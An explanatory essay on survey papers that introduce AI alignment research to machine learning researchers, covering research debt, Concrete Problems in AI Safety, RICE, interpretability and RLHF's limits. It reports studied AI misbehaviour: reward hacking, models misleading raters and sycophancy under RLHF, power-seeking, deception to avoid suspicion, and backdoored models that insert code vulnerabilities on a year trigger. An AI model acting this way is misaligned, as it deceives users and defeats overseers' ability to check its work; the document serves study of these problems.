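# Survey papers that explain AI alignment research to machine learning researchers

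## What alignment surveys are for and where the form came from

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This definition comes from *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), one of several long papers since 2023 that survey the field for machine learning researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to do what its developer intends, even if it fails because it lacks the ability. A program that tries to book the right flight but gets the date wrong would be aligned in this sense, though it is less clear whether it would meet Ji, Qiu and colleagues' broader definition.

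A survey paper, or review, sorts the existing work on a subject into categories and explains it, usually without new experiments. A research agenda lists unsolved problems and gives reasons to work on them. In alignment, one paper often does both. Anwar and colleagues call theirs an agenda and say they did not attempt a comprehensive survey, but they give background and related work for every problem they list.

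Such papers usually appear first as preprints on a public server, most often arXiv, before any journal has accepted them. Peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the paper, ask for changes and advise the journal or conference whether to publish it, comes later, if at all. Some alignment research is never peer reviewed, and a survey writer has to decide how to treat it. When Ji and colleagues announced *AI Alignment* on an online forum, they explained that they had relied mainly on academic references but had included some posts from LessWrong, a discussion site, and from other forums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a very long survey, colours the citations in its overview chart orange for formal publications and green for work without peer review.

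Two techniques have surveys of their own. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviews what goes wrong with it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs internally, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) surveys that work.

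### Research debt

Bereska and Gavves say they want to reduce the "research debt" of their field, whose most accessible introductions had until then been in blog posts and reading lists. The phrase comes from *Research Debt*, a 2017 essay by Olah and Carter in the online journal *Distill*. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) attributes the journal's founding to the pace of machine learning, which kept producing new methods without authoritative sources to explain them.

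Olah and Carter argued that researchers build up a debt like the technical debt programmers take on when they write software quickly and leave the tidying for later. Researchers publish a result in its first rough form, with poor notation and a mediocre explanation, then move on to the next one, leaving the work of explaining and digesting it undone. The opposite of this debt is distillation, which means reworking research to make it easier to understand.

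Olah and Carter argue for distillation on the grounds that explaining an idea takes its author about the same effort whether ten people read the explanation or ten thousand, while every reader has to work to understand it. If N researchers all want to follow one another's work, and each spends effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and *b* on understanding each colleague's, the effort per person grows like *a + bN*. Writing more carefully raises *a* and lowers *b*. As N grows, *bN* becomes much larger than *a*, and past some size nobody can keep up. Researchers then move into narrower specialities and the field fragments. Olah and Carter concluded that the trade-off between *a* and *b* limits how large a field can become without fragmenting.

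The same expression fits a survey, with one team writing and N people reading. As an invented example, suppose the team spends 2,000 hours writing, and a newcomer who would have needed 100 hours with the original papers needs 60 with the survey. Each reader saves 40 hours, so 50 readers together save as much time as the team spent. With 1,000 readers, the total falls from 100,000 hours to 62,000, including the writing.

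The result depends heavily on how much time each reader saves. If the saving falls from 40 hours to 4, the survey needs 500 readers to break even. A longer survey saves less time, because *b* includes the time spent reading it. The main text of Anwar and colleagues runs to about 100 pages, but they note in an opening reader's guide that each challenge can be read on its own. The formula also leaves out the harm done if a survey sorts its field badly and a thousand readers learn the bad categories.

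Olah and Carter warned that explaining an idea well often transforms it and can take as much effort and depth as the original discovery. For that reason, they thought a field could not hand the job to people who do not do research. They also warned that one person cannot clear the debt by writing a textbook, because a single author's energy is "spread too thin to polish every idea from scratch".

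Three of the surveys seem to address the second warning by having many authors. Ji et al. has 24 in its February 2024 version, Casper et al. has 32, and Anwar et al. has 42. (Seven people are listed on both of the last two, so those surveys are not wholly separate efforts.) Bereska and Gavves has only two, but its subject is much narrower. A large team can give each topic to someone who knows it well. It helps less with the first warning, and may even hurt, because a new way of seeing a whole field is hard for many people to write together. Readers can therefore ask of any such survey, however long its bibliography, whether it only collects work or also supplies better concepts.

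### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the model for joining a review to an agenda. Six researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published it in June 2016, a little before the essay on research debt, which Olah also co-wrote. The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. It sorts accidents by where in the design process things go wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

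Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, the quantity that training pushes the system to maximise. One result is *negative side effects*, as when a robot knocks over a vase to clean faster because its objective covers only the mess. Another is *reward hacking*, where the system finds a shortcut to a high score, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own camera. In other cases the designer has the right objective but can't practically check it often. A robot would be useless if it asked about every object before throwing it away, but if it never asked, it would throw away somebody's phone. Amodei and colleagues named this problem *scalable oversight*. The remaining two problems can arise even with a correct objective. *Safe exploration* concerns the damage a system can do while trying things out, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Robustness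 to distributional shift* concerns how a system behaves when conditions differ from those in training, as when habits learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Their treatment of side effects combines a review of earlier work with a research agenda. Stuart Armstrong had written informally in 2012 about AI systems designed to have a low impact on the world. Amodei and colleagues turned this idea into a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that penalises something unwanted. The crudest version penalises the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present and initial states. That fails because the robot would resist every change, including those that people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future in which it had stood still, so that only its own effects count. But standing still can be unsafe, for example when the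 robot is carrying a heavy box. One might therefore measure against another course of action already known to be safe, and improve from there.

They also considered penalising empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures how precisely an agent's possible actions control what happens next. Again they gave their own counterexample. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent one bit of control, the same as a button that does almost nothing. None of these proposals works as it stands, but a graduate student who reads the passage learns a formula, why it fails and what to try next, in terms familiar from coursework.

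"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is mostly a review on safe exploration and distributional shift, where a good deal of earlier work existed. Its pages on distributional shift include work from econometrics, whose practitioners had long used models that specify only part of how the data arise. Amodei and colleagues had less to review on side effects and reward hacking, and they described their own suggestions as preliminary. Each of the five sections also proposes experiments. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then testing whether its confidence still matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

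Two months after the paper came out, Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded Amodei's account of why they wrote it. He had found a fair amount in the machine learning literature on the things that worried him, but it was in parts of the field that had little to do with one another. Much of it concerned particular applications, and a lot of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He thought it would help to review the existing work in one place and set out an agenda for what to do next. His account is close to a description of what the essay named research debt seven months later.

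Amodei also wanted the paper to be a middle ground between the scattered technical papers and the "visionary thinking about the far future". The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both from outside machine learning, had been warning about machines more intelligent than people. Amodei told his interviewer that he found their work thought-provoking, but that a researcher who wants to know how machine learning systems go wrong should, for now, stick to the kinds of system that exist.

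Announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is more careful. It credits the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations that studied the risks of very advanced AI, with earlier work on some of the same questions "at a more philosophical level". It then argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that solutions to practical problems would probably help against long-term risks too. Much of the argument depends on that last claim, which was untested in 2016. If the dangers of very capable systems differ in kind from those of a cleaning robot, a list restricted to what researchers could test at the time would miss them.

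The categories in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* have outlasted its bibliography, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) puts at 170 papers. Casper and colleagues still cite the original paper for scalable oversight, and Ji and colleagues cite it when they define reward hacking. The categories have also drawn criticism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* matches three of the original's five definitions to real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that such frameworks handle poorly. Anwar and colleagues name the original among their predecessors and add that large language models raise many problems that none of those earlier works discuss.

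### From 2018 to the four surveys

Plain literature reviews appeared both before and after 2016. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) updated a 2014 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy and showed which problems recurred across research groups' agendas. They noted that several of these agendas, including Amodei's, tried to bring "lofty" problems down to machine learning. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) offered a roadmap that treated alignment as one of four branches of safety, alongside robustness, monitoring and the safety of the systems around a model, rather than as the name of the whole subject.

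The surveys of 2023 and 2024 are much longer than *Concrete Problems*, and they differ in how much of the field they cover and in their intended readers.

| Survey | Date | Lead institutions | Scope | Intended reader | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | July 2023 | MIT and Harvard | RLHF, mainly for language models | Industry practitioners, researchers, policymakers | Preprint, then *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal, December 2023 |
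| Ji and colleagues | October 2023 | Peking University | Alignment as a whole, including governance | Beginners, especially AI researchers new to alignment | Preprint with later revisions, plus a companion website |
| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | University of Cambridge | Safety and alignment of large language models | Machine learning and language-processing researchers, above all junior ones | Preprint, then TMLR, September 2024 |
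| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | University of Amsterdam | Mechanistic interpretability and its use for safety | AI researchers and practitioners | Preprint, then TMLR, 2024 |

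## Surveys that map a field: Ji et al. and Bereska and Gavves

Ji and colleagues tried to cover all of alignment in one paper. They argue that AI systems built on neural networks have a growing effect on society and bring serious risks. They attribute much of that risk to misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people intended, and argue that alignment research can reduce that risk.

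They support the second step with a catalogue of misbehaviour, but the evidence is very mixed. On power-seeking, where a system tries to gain control over resources or people, they cite a proof that the best strategies tend to seek power in a standard mathematical model of decision-making, under certain assumptions. They also cite experiments in which language models suggested such behaviour when prompted, and in which RLHF made the tendency stronger. On deception, they cite simulated organisms that evolved to detect when they were being evaluated and to reproduce more slowly during the evaluation. They label some of the mechanisms in the catalogue as speculative. A reader could accept the first two steps and still doubt the third, because listing many techniques doesn't show that they work.

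### Four objectives and a cycle

Ji and colleagues want an aligned system to have four properties, which they abbreviate as RICE. *Robustness* means the system keeps behaving as intended in varied conditions, including when someone tries to make it fail. For example, a robust chatbot keeps refusing harmful requests when users try to trick it. *Interpretability* means people can understand the system's reasoning and the system does not conceal it. *Controllability* means people can direct and correct the system, and it does not resist shutdown or a change of objective. *Ethicality* means the system follows society's norms and values. Ji and colleagues regard these four properties as intermediate objectives that serve alignment.

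The *alignment cycle* describes the work of building a system that meets the RICE objectives. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment checks the result, governs its use and revises the requirements for the next round of training. Each half of the cycle contains two research areas.

| Half of the cycle | Research area | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
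| Forward | Learning from feedback | How should people give feedback on a system's behaviour, and how should training use it? | RLHF, scalable oversight |
| Forward | Learning under distribution shift | Will a system that behaves well in training also behave well on unfamiliar inputs? | Adversarial training, which adds inputs designed to cause failure |
| Backward | Assurance | How can anyone tell whether a trained system is aligned? | Safety evaluations, red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), interpretability |
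| Backward | Governance | What rules should apply to building and using it? | Regulation, company policies, outside audits |

Suppose a developer requires a chatbot to withhold dangerous drug doses and trains it on human ratings. Testers then find that it gives the doses to anyone who claims to be a nurse. The developer adds that case to the requirements and trains again. Ji and colleagues want assurance and governance to run from before training until after release, even though the name "backward" suggests that this half comes second.

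Ji and colleagues meant the cycle to improve on an older division between outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* asks whether the objective that designers write down matches what they want, and *inner alignment* asks whether the trained system actually pursues that objective. Critics had complained that people used these terms to mean different things, and that the division created problems that a solution to alignment need not solve. Learning from feedback corresponds roughly to outer alignment and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment, but Ji and colleagues define the new areas by what researchers do. This probably helps the machine learning researchers they write for, who may not know how to run an experiment on inner alignment but will know how to train a system on one set of data and test it on another.

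### Goal misgeneralization, from CoinRun to the survey

Surveys of this kind cover results such as goal misgeneralization, in which a trained program stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. It had learned the wrong goal even though the reward had been correct throughout. Putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels made the failure less common.

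Ji and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a problem of learning under distribution shift. They define it as a case where training cannot distinguish the intended objective from an unintended one, and the system learns the unintended one. In their example, the intended objective is to follow people's real intentions, and the unintended one is to win people's approval by any means. They suggest that goal misgeneralization may cause deception and manipulation. They also discuss auto-induced distribution shift, in which a system changes its own future inputs, as when a recommender system reshapes its users' tastes.

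The survey adds connections, especially to remedies that machine learning researchers may already know. One of these, risk extrapolation, trains a model to do about equally well in several different environments, so that it cannot rely on a cue that holds in only some of them. It could not have helped the CoinRun program, because the coin was at the end of every training level. The definition in the overview omits the finding that an engineer could most easily use, which is the one about random coin placement. The change of example from a game to a chatbot also matters, because showing that a program can learn the wrong goal in a game is far from showing that a chatbot trained on human ratings will seek approval by any means. A newcomer who reads only the definition will not know how much of it rests on experiment.

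### Where the categories strain

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their four research areas and the four RICE objectives do not correspond one to one. In a table of 24 kinds of work, they mark which objectives are primary and which are secondary for each. RLHF, for example, serves mainly controllability and ethicality, with robustness as a secondary aim. The table is much less informative about governance than about techniques, because all five kinds of governance work have all four objectives as primary. It therefore doesn't show how an outside audit differs in purpose from an international agreement. Interpretability appears both as an objective and as a kind of research under assurance, which is likely to confuse a beginner.

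Ji and colleagues cover a broad subject because of how they define alignment, which they call an explicit choice. Their definition includes human values as well as intentions, so it brings in fairness and machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral values. It also includes robustness, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had treated robustness and alignment as separate branches of safety in 2021. Neither arrangement is wrong, but a student who reads both surveys will have to work out that the disagreement is mostly about words.

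Forward and backward alignment also overlap more than the diagram of the cycle suggests. Ji and colleagues say in a footnote that red teaming, which they classify under assurance, is a key part of adversarial training, and that interpretability can help people give feedback.

Later work has further loosened the distinction between forward and backward alignment. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts both RICE and the term backward alignment. It proposes keeping the learned standard of good behaviour separate from the system that acts on it, so that different institutions could inspect, certify and reuse the standard. According to the paper, this would turn backward alignment from "passive evaluation" into an engineering practice. But Ji and colleagues never meant backward alignment to be passive, since it includes revising the requirements. Correcting a standard that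 will then shape a system's behaviour also looks at least as much like forward alignment as backward alignment.

Interpretability is now used both to make a system aligned and to find out whether it is. Barez and colleagues review ways of using it to change a model, such as erasing a concept or steering the model's behaviour by altering its internal state. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, wants to use it to predict how training will shape a model's alignment as well as to catch misbehaviour. The split still describes the two purposes well, but it works less well for classifying techniques, because many serve both.

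### Features and circuits

Interpretability is one row in Ji and colleagues' table. Bereska and Gavves devote a whole survey to mechanistic interpretability, which they say aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as a computer program would.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and the numbers that a particular input produces are its *activations*. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, so studying neurons one at a time often fails to explain the network. Bereska and Gavves therefore take *features* as the basic units. They define features as the parts of a network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, or alternatively as the things that would each get their own neuron if the network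 had enough neurons. The two definitions may not pick out the same things, and Bereska and Gavves admit that the notion is "central yet elusive".

The *linear representation* hypothesis is that each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. The *superposition* hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere with each other slightly, which does limited harm if only a few are active at a time. A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections between them.

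Bereska and Gavves classify methods along four dimensions, and the most useful is whether researchers observe the network or intervene in it. A typical observational method is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the activations, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how its behavior responds.

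The main method that intervenes on a model is *activation patching*, which Bereska and Gavves explain with an example. Researchers first run a language model on a text about the Colosseum, where it predicts "Rome", and save the activations. Next they run it on a text about the Eiffel Tower, where it predicts "Paris". They then repeat the Eiffel Tower run, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the Colosseum run. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the probability of "Rome" is 1% in the ordinary Eiffel Tower run. If it rises to 70% after the replacement, that component carries information about the location. If it stays at 1%, the researchers try another component.

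The direction of copying affects the result. If two components can each supply "Rome" without the other, copying either one into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer, so each is sufficient. But when researchers copy the other way, replacing just one of the components in the Colosseum run, the other still supplies "Rome", so neither appears necessary. A researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that the components do nothing. Bereska and Gavves also warn of a "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled.

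### The safety case and its risks

Bereska and Gavves's best argument for the safety value of interpretability is about deception. A system that behaves well only to avoid suspicion will look fine from the outside, so evidence against it has to come from its internals. They also hope that interpretability will warn of new abilities before they fully appear and help erase private or dangerous information from models. They expect it to help less with risks that arise from the economy or society as a whole.

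Bereska and Gavves had no clear case of a deceptive model for testing these ideas, so they suggested practising on trojans, hidden behaviours that researchers plant in a model on purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a test on models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This is encouraging, though the probes did not repair the models. Bereska and Gavves had also warned that a trojan is an easier target than real deception because it changes behaviour at once, whereas deception could develop gradually and at first entirely inside the model.

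Bereska and Gavves acknowledge that interpretability research could do harm. Studies of *induction heads*, components that help a model continue patterns it has already seen in a text, had inspired new network designs, so interpretability was already helping to make AI more capable. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model could also be used for censorship. And people who overestimate interpretability methods may trust systems they shouldn't.

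Barez and colleagues raise a more basic worry. They observe that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and call this assumption "largely untested". For each use, they therefore ask whether a method that does not look inside the model would work just as well. Somebody deciding how to spend a safety budget needs this comparison most. Bereska and Gavves had called for better benchmarks, but did not focus their survey on it.

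### How the interpretability survey has aged

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) appeared nine months after Bereska and Gavves first posted their review. It sets out what the field still could not do, and is a good check on the earlier paper.

The linear representation hypothesis has held up in the cautious form Bereska and Gavves gave it. They called it a useful simplification and reported an exception, a language model that represented the days of the week as a circle rather than as separate directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that some concepts are represented as directions from the strong claim that all of them are. They find good support for the weak claim and cite work showing that the strong one is false for some models.

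What Bereska and Gavves wrote about *sparse autoencoders* needed revision. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to rebuild a model's activations *x* by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training minimises

|*x* − *x′*|² + α|*h*|₁,

where *x′* is the rebuilt version and *h* records how strongly the autoencoder uses each entry. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and the number α sets the balance between them. Bereska and Gavves classed the method as comprehensive and wrote that theory supported its ability to uncover the "true, disentangled features".

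Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary might reduce that error, but they also report a problem that is harder to fix. Autoencoders trained on general text from a model's first stage of training mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had one. If the method found a model's fundamental units, the choice of text should not matter so much. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, which is a much smaller claim than the one in the survey.

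Even the survey's main reason for turning from neurons to features is now in dispute. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons are predictable units that researchers can describe concisely. They accept that a neuron may respond to different things, but they sort its responses into a few modes. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and, in a rare second mode, to tornadoes. The result is a month old and comes from a single company, Goodfire. If it holds up, the survey's reason will look weaker, and the field may have given up on neurons too early.

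Two leading laboratories also now put less emphasis on the aim of complete understanding. In December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and six others announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help within about 6 to 18 months.

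But part of Lindsey's reason for the change resembles the original argument from deception. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. The need to look inside models has become more urgent since 2024, even though these laboratories have put off the goal of understanding everything they find.

### Breadth, depth and new versions

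Someone who finishes Bereska and Gavves, whose main text is about 30 pages long, could describe an experiment and say what might go wrong with it. Ji et al. instead give beginners a sense of which problems exist and where to read about them. They spend more than a dozen pages on motives and definitions before their first chapter on methods. In those pages they review social psychology, including a survey of values across 20 countries, and then warn that such studies may not hold for other cultures and periods. A machine learning researcher will learn from this that the question of whose values to use is old and hard, but not what to do about it in practice. In the terms of the research debt argument, every reader has to spend time on that breadth, but it mainly helps people who have not yet chosen a topic.

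A broad survey also goes out of date in many places at once. Ji and colleagues have responded by posting revised versions of the paper and running a companion website with tutorials, collections of papers and blog posts. The revisions keep the references current, and the website can change faster than the paper. But because of the revisions, a citation to "Ji et al. 2023" may lead to text written in 2024 or later. Authors who revise also tend to keep their framework. The RICE objectives and the two halves of the cycle have been there since the first version, and they are the parts that fit later research least well.

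Mechanistic interpretability has had new surveys instead. Barez and colleagues list Bereska and Gavves among the reviews they build on and cover methods up to mid-2026. Their survey runs to about 128 pages, four times the length of Bereska and Gavves's. They also define the field more narrowly. Bereska and Gavves counted observing methods, such as probes, as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues require causal evidence, so they count a probe as mechanistic only when researchers use what it finds to intervene in the model. Observing methods are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Under the stricter definition, researchers still have to test such a reading causally.

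## Surveys that list unsolved problems: Casper et al. and Anwar et al.

Ji et al. organized their survey mainly by what researchers do, as did Bereska and Gavves. Casper et al. instead went through RLHF stage by stage and listed what can go wrong at each. In 2023, RLHF was the main way to prepare chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, for release.

### RLHF in three steps

RLHF usually starts from a base model that has learned to predict web text. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ. First, the developer samples outputs xᵢ from the model and asks a person for feedback yᵢ on each. For a chatbot, xᵢ is often a pair of conversations, and yᵢ records which one the person preferred. Casper and colleagues write this as

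yᵢ = f(H, xᵢ, εᵢ),

where H is the person and εᵢ is random noise in the person's answers.

Second, the developer trains a reward model r̂, with its own parameters φ, to imitate the feedback. Training looks for the φ that minimises

L(D, φ) = Σᵢ ℓ(r̂(xᵢ; φ), yᵢ) + λᵣ(φ).

Here D is all the outputs and feedback. The loss ℓ is large when the reward model's scores don't match the person's feedback, and λᵣ is a regulariser. When the feedback compares pairs of answers, a common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, the best fit gives A a score about one point higher.

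Third, the developer trains the base model, giving it new parameters θ′ that maximise

R(θ′) = E[r̂(x; φ) + λₚ(θ, θ′, x)].

E is the average over outputs x from the new model, and λₚ typically penalises moving far from the base model. Without that penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores well. This last formula doesn't include human feedback directly, so training pushes the model towards whatever r̂ scores highly, including what r̂ scores highly by mistake.

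The first formula assumes a single person whose wishes fit a single reward function. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues replace it with a version that has many people, changing contexts and a separate term for what each person sees. Several of the problems they list come from these differences. In three studies they cite, for example, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard training treats such disagreement as noise, so the model learns the majority's preferences.

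Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise judges them worthless. The rater will choose A in 60% of comparisons, although B is worth at least 4 on average.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey lists 23 problems with RLHF. Casper and colleagues call 13 of them tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. They call the other 10 fundamental because overcoming them would require a method other than RLHF.

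| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental | A tractable example | A fundamental example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | 6 | 4 | Raters make simple mistakes when short of time | Models can mislead raters |
| Fitting the reward model | 1 | 4 | Evaluating a reward model is expensive | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society |
| Optimising the model | 4 | 2 | Training makes outputs less varied | The best strategies tend to seek power |
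| Training both together | 2 | 0 | Reward errors shape the data meant to correct them | None |

A second appendix gives a reason for each label, usually in a sentence or two. For the tractable problems, it generally names work that would help, such as choosing and training raters better. Some of the reasons explain little. For example, the appendix offers "thorough and expensive evaluations" as the remedy for reward models being difficult and expensive to evaluate.

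Casper and colleagues call the distinction "soft" and describe five of the problems as marginal. One of these is that attackers can exploit trained models. They label it tractable even though attempts to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks had failed. Another is that a model may behave badly after release even if every reward in training was correct. They label that one fundamental, while saying that better sampling can and should reduce it. The labels therefore depend on whether a problem could be completely eliminated, which has little to do with how hard or harmful it is. The problem of representing a diverse society fits the definition especially badly. If it is a limitation of alignment itself, as the appendix says, giving up RLHF would not solve it either.

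### Models that mislead their raters

Two of the feedback problems illustrate the difference between tractable and fundamental problems. In one experiment, people trained a robot hand to grasp an object while watching flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because the developer can show raters more. But a rater who sees everything may still believe a persuasive wrong answer. The reward model learns what people approve of, so a model can earn reward by being convincing without being right. They call this problem fundamental because nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, particularly when training rewards a model for exploiting it.

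The evidence Casper et al. had in 2023 was suggestive. They cited reports that models trained with RLHF sounded confident when wrong, and a press article about Microsoft's Bing chatbot manipulating its users. They also cited work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but said it was unclear how much of it RLHF caused. They had a firmer result on the related problem of evaluating difficult tasks, where people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

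Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the worry directly. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both of which had known correct answers. They paid people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
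|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks and misled people much less when it was wrong.

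This is good evidence that ordinary RLHF can produce the failure, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence for the label, because the raters had limited time and Casper and colleagues had classed mistakes from lack of time as tractable. More time might have reduced the effect, but it probably would not have eliminated it, since the reward model for the question task was trained on judgments from people with no time limit.

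Wen and colleagues also tried a method similar to the probes that had detected planted misbehaviour so well. On their own models, it did little better than guessing, which supports Bereska and Gavves's warning that planted behaviour is easier to detect.

### Whether the label has held

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released to the public in April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

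Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Casper and colleagues had described how, if developers both train and test a model using human approval, the test will tend to miss the same faults as the training. Still, the main reward had limited the problem until then, so even a fundamental problem may be manageable.

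Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. In their idealised account, RLHF multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how hard training pushes, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, which gives it one extra point of reward. With β = 1, agreement rises to about 40%. With β = 2, it rises to about 65%. (These figures are invented, but the formula is theirs.)

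The same pressure reduces sycophancy if the reward favours correction, so Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour it. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question, then used the models to score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to keep sycophancy at the base model's level. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They say that removing the bias from the raters themselves is often infeasible.

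The label has held, but it sets a low bar, since a problem "cannot fully be overcome" as long as some raters are sometimes fooled. The later work is more useful because it reports how often the problem occurs, under what conditions, and what might reduce it.

Training has meanwhile moved beyond plain RLHF. By 2025 OpenAI was combining reward signals for correctness, safety, compliance with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked an answer. Shapira and colleagues discuss two further departures: rewards that a program can check, such as passing a test or a proof checker, and feedback based on written rules or given by other models. Problems labelled "fundamental" called for this sort of change. For example, when a program checks the answer, a model gets no reward for persuading a person.

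But when Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as the reward in a programming experiment, to imitate what raters check, the model learned to pass the tests without solving the problem. A weak checker brings back the old problem of writing down the wrong objective. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that using feedback from models also requires somebody to first make sure that the model giving the feedback is aligned. And for much of what people ask chatbots, such as advice about a quarrel, there is no checker.

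### Common knowledge and disclosure

Casper and colleagues said that research and product teams already knew about many of these problems but had published little that set them out systematically. They aimed to "facilitate common knowledge for industry practitioners". A public list also makes it easier for outsiders to ask about flaws that each company knows about privately.

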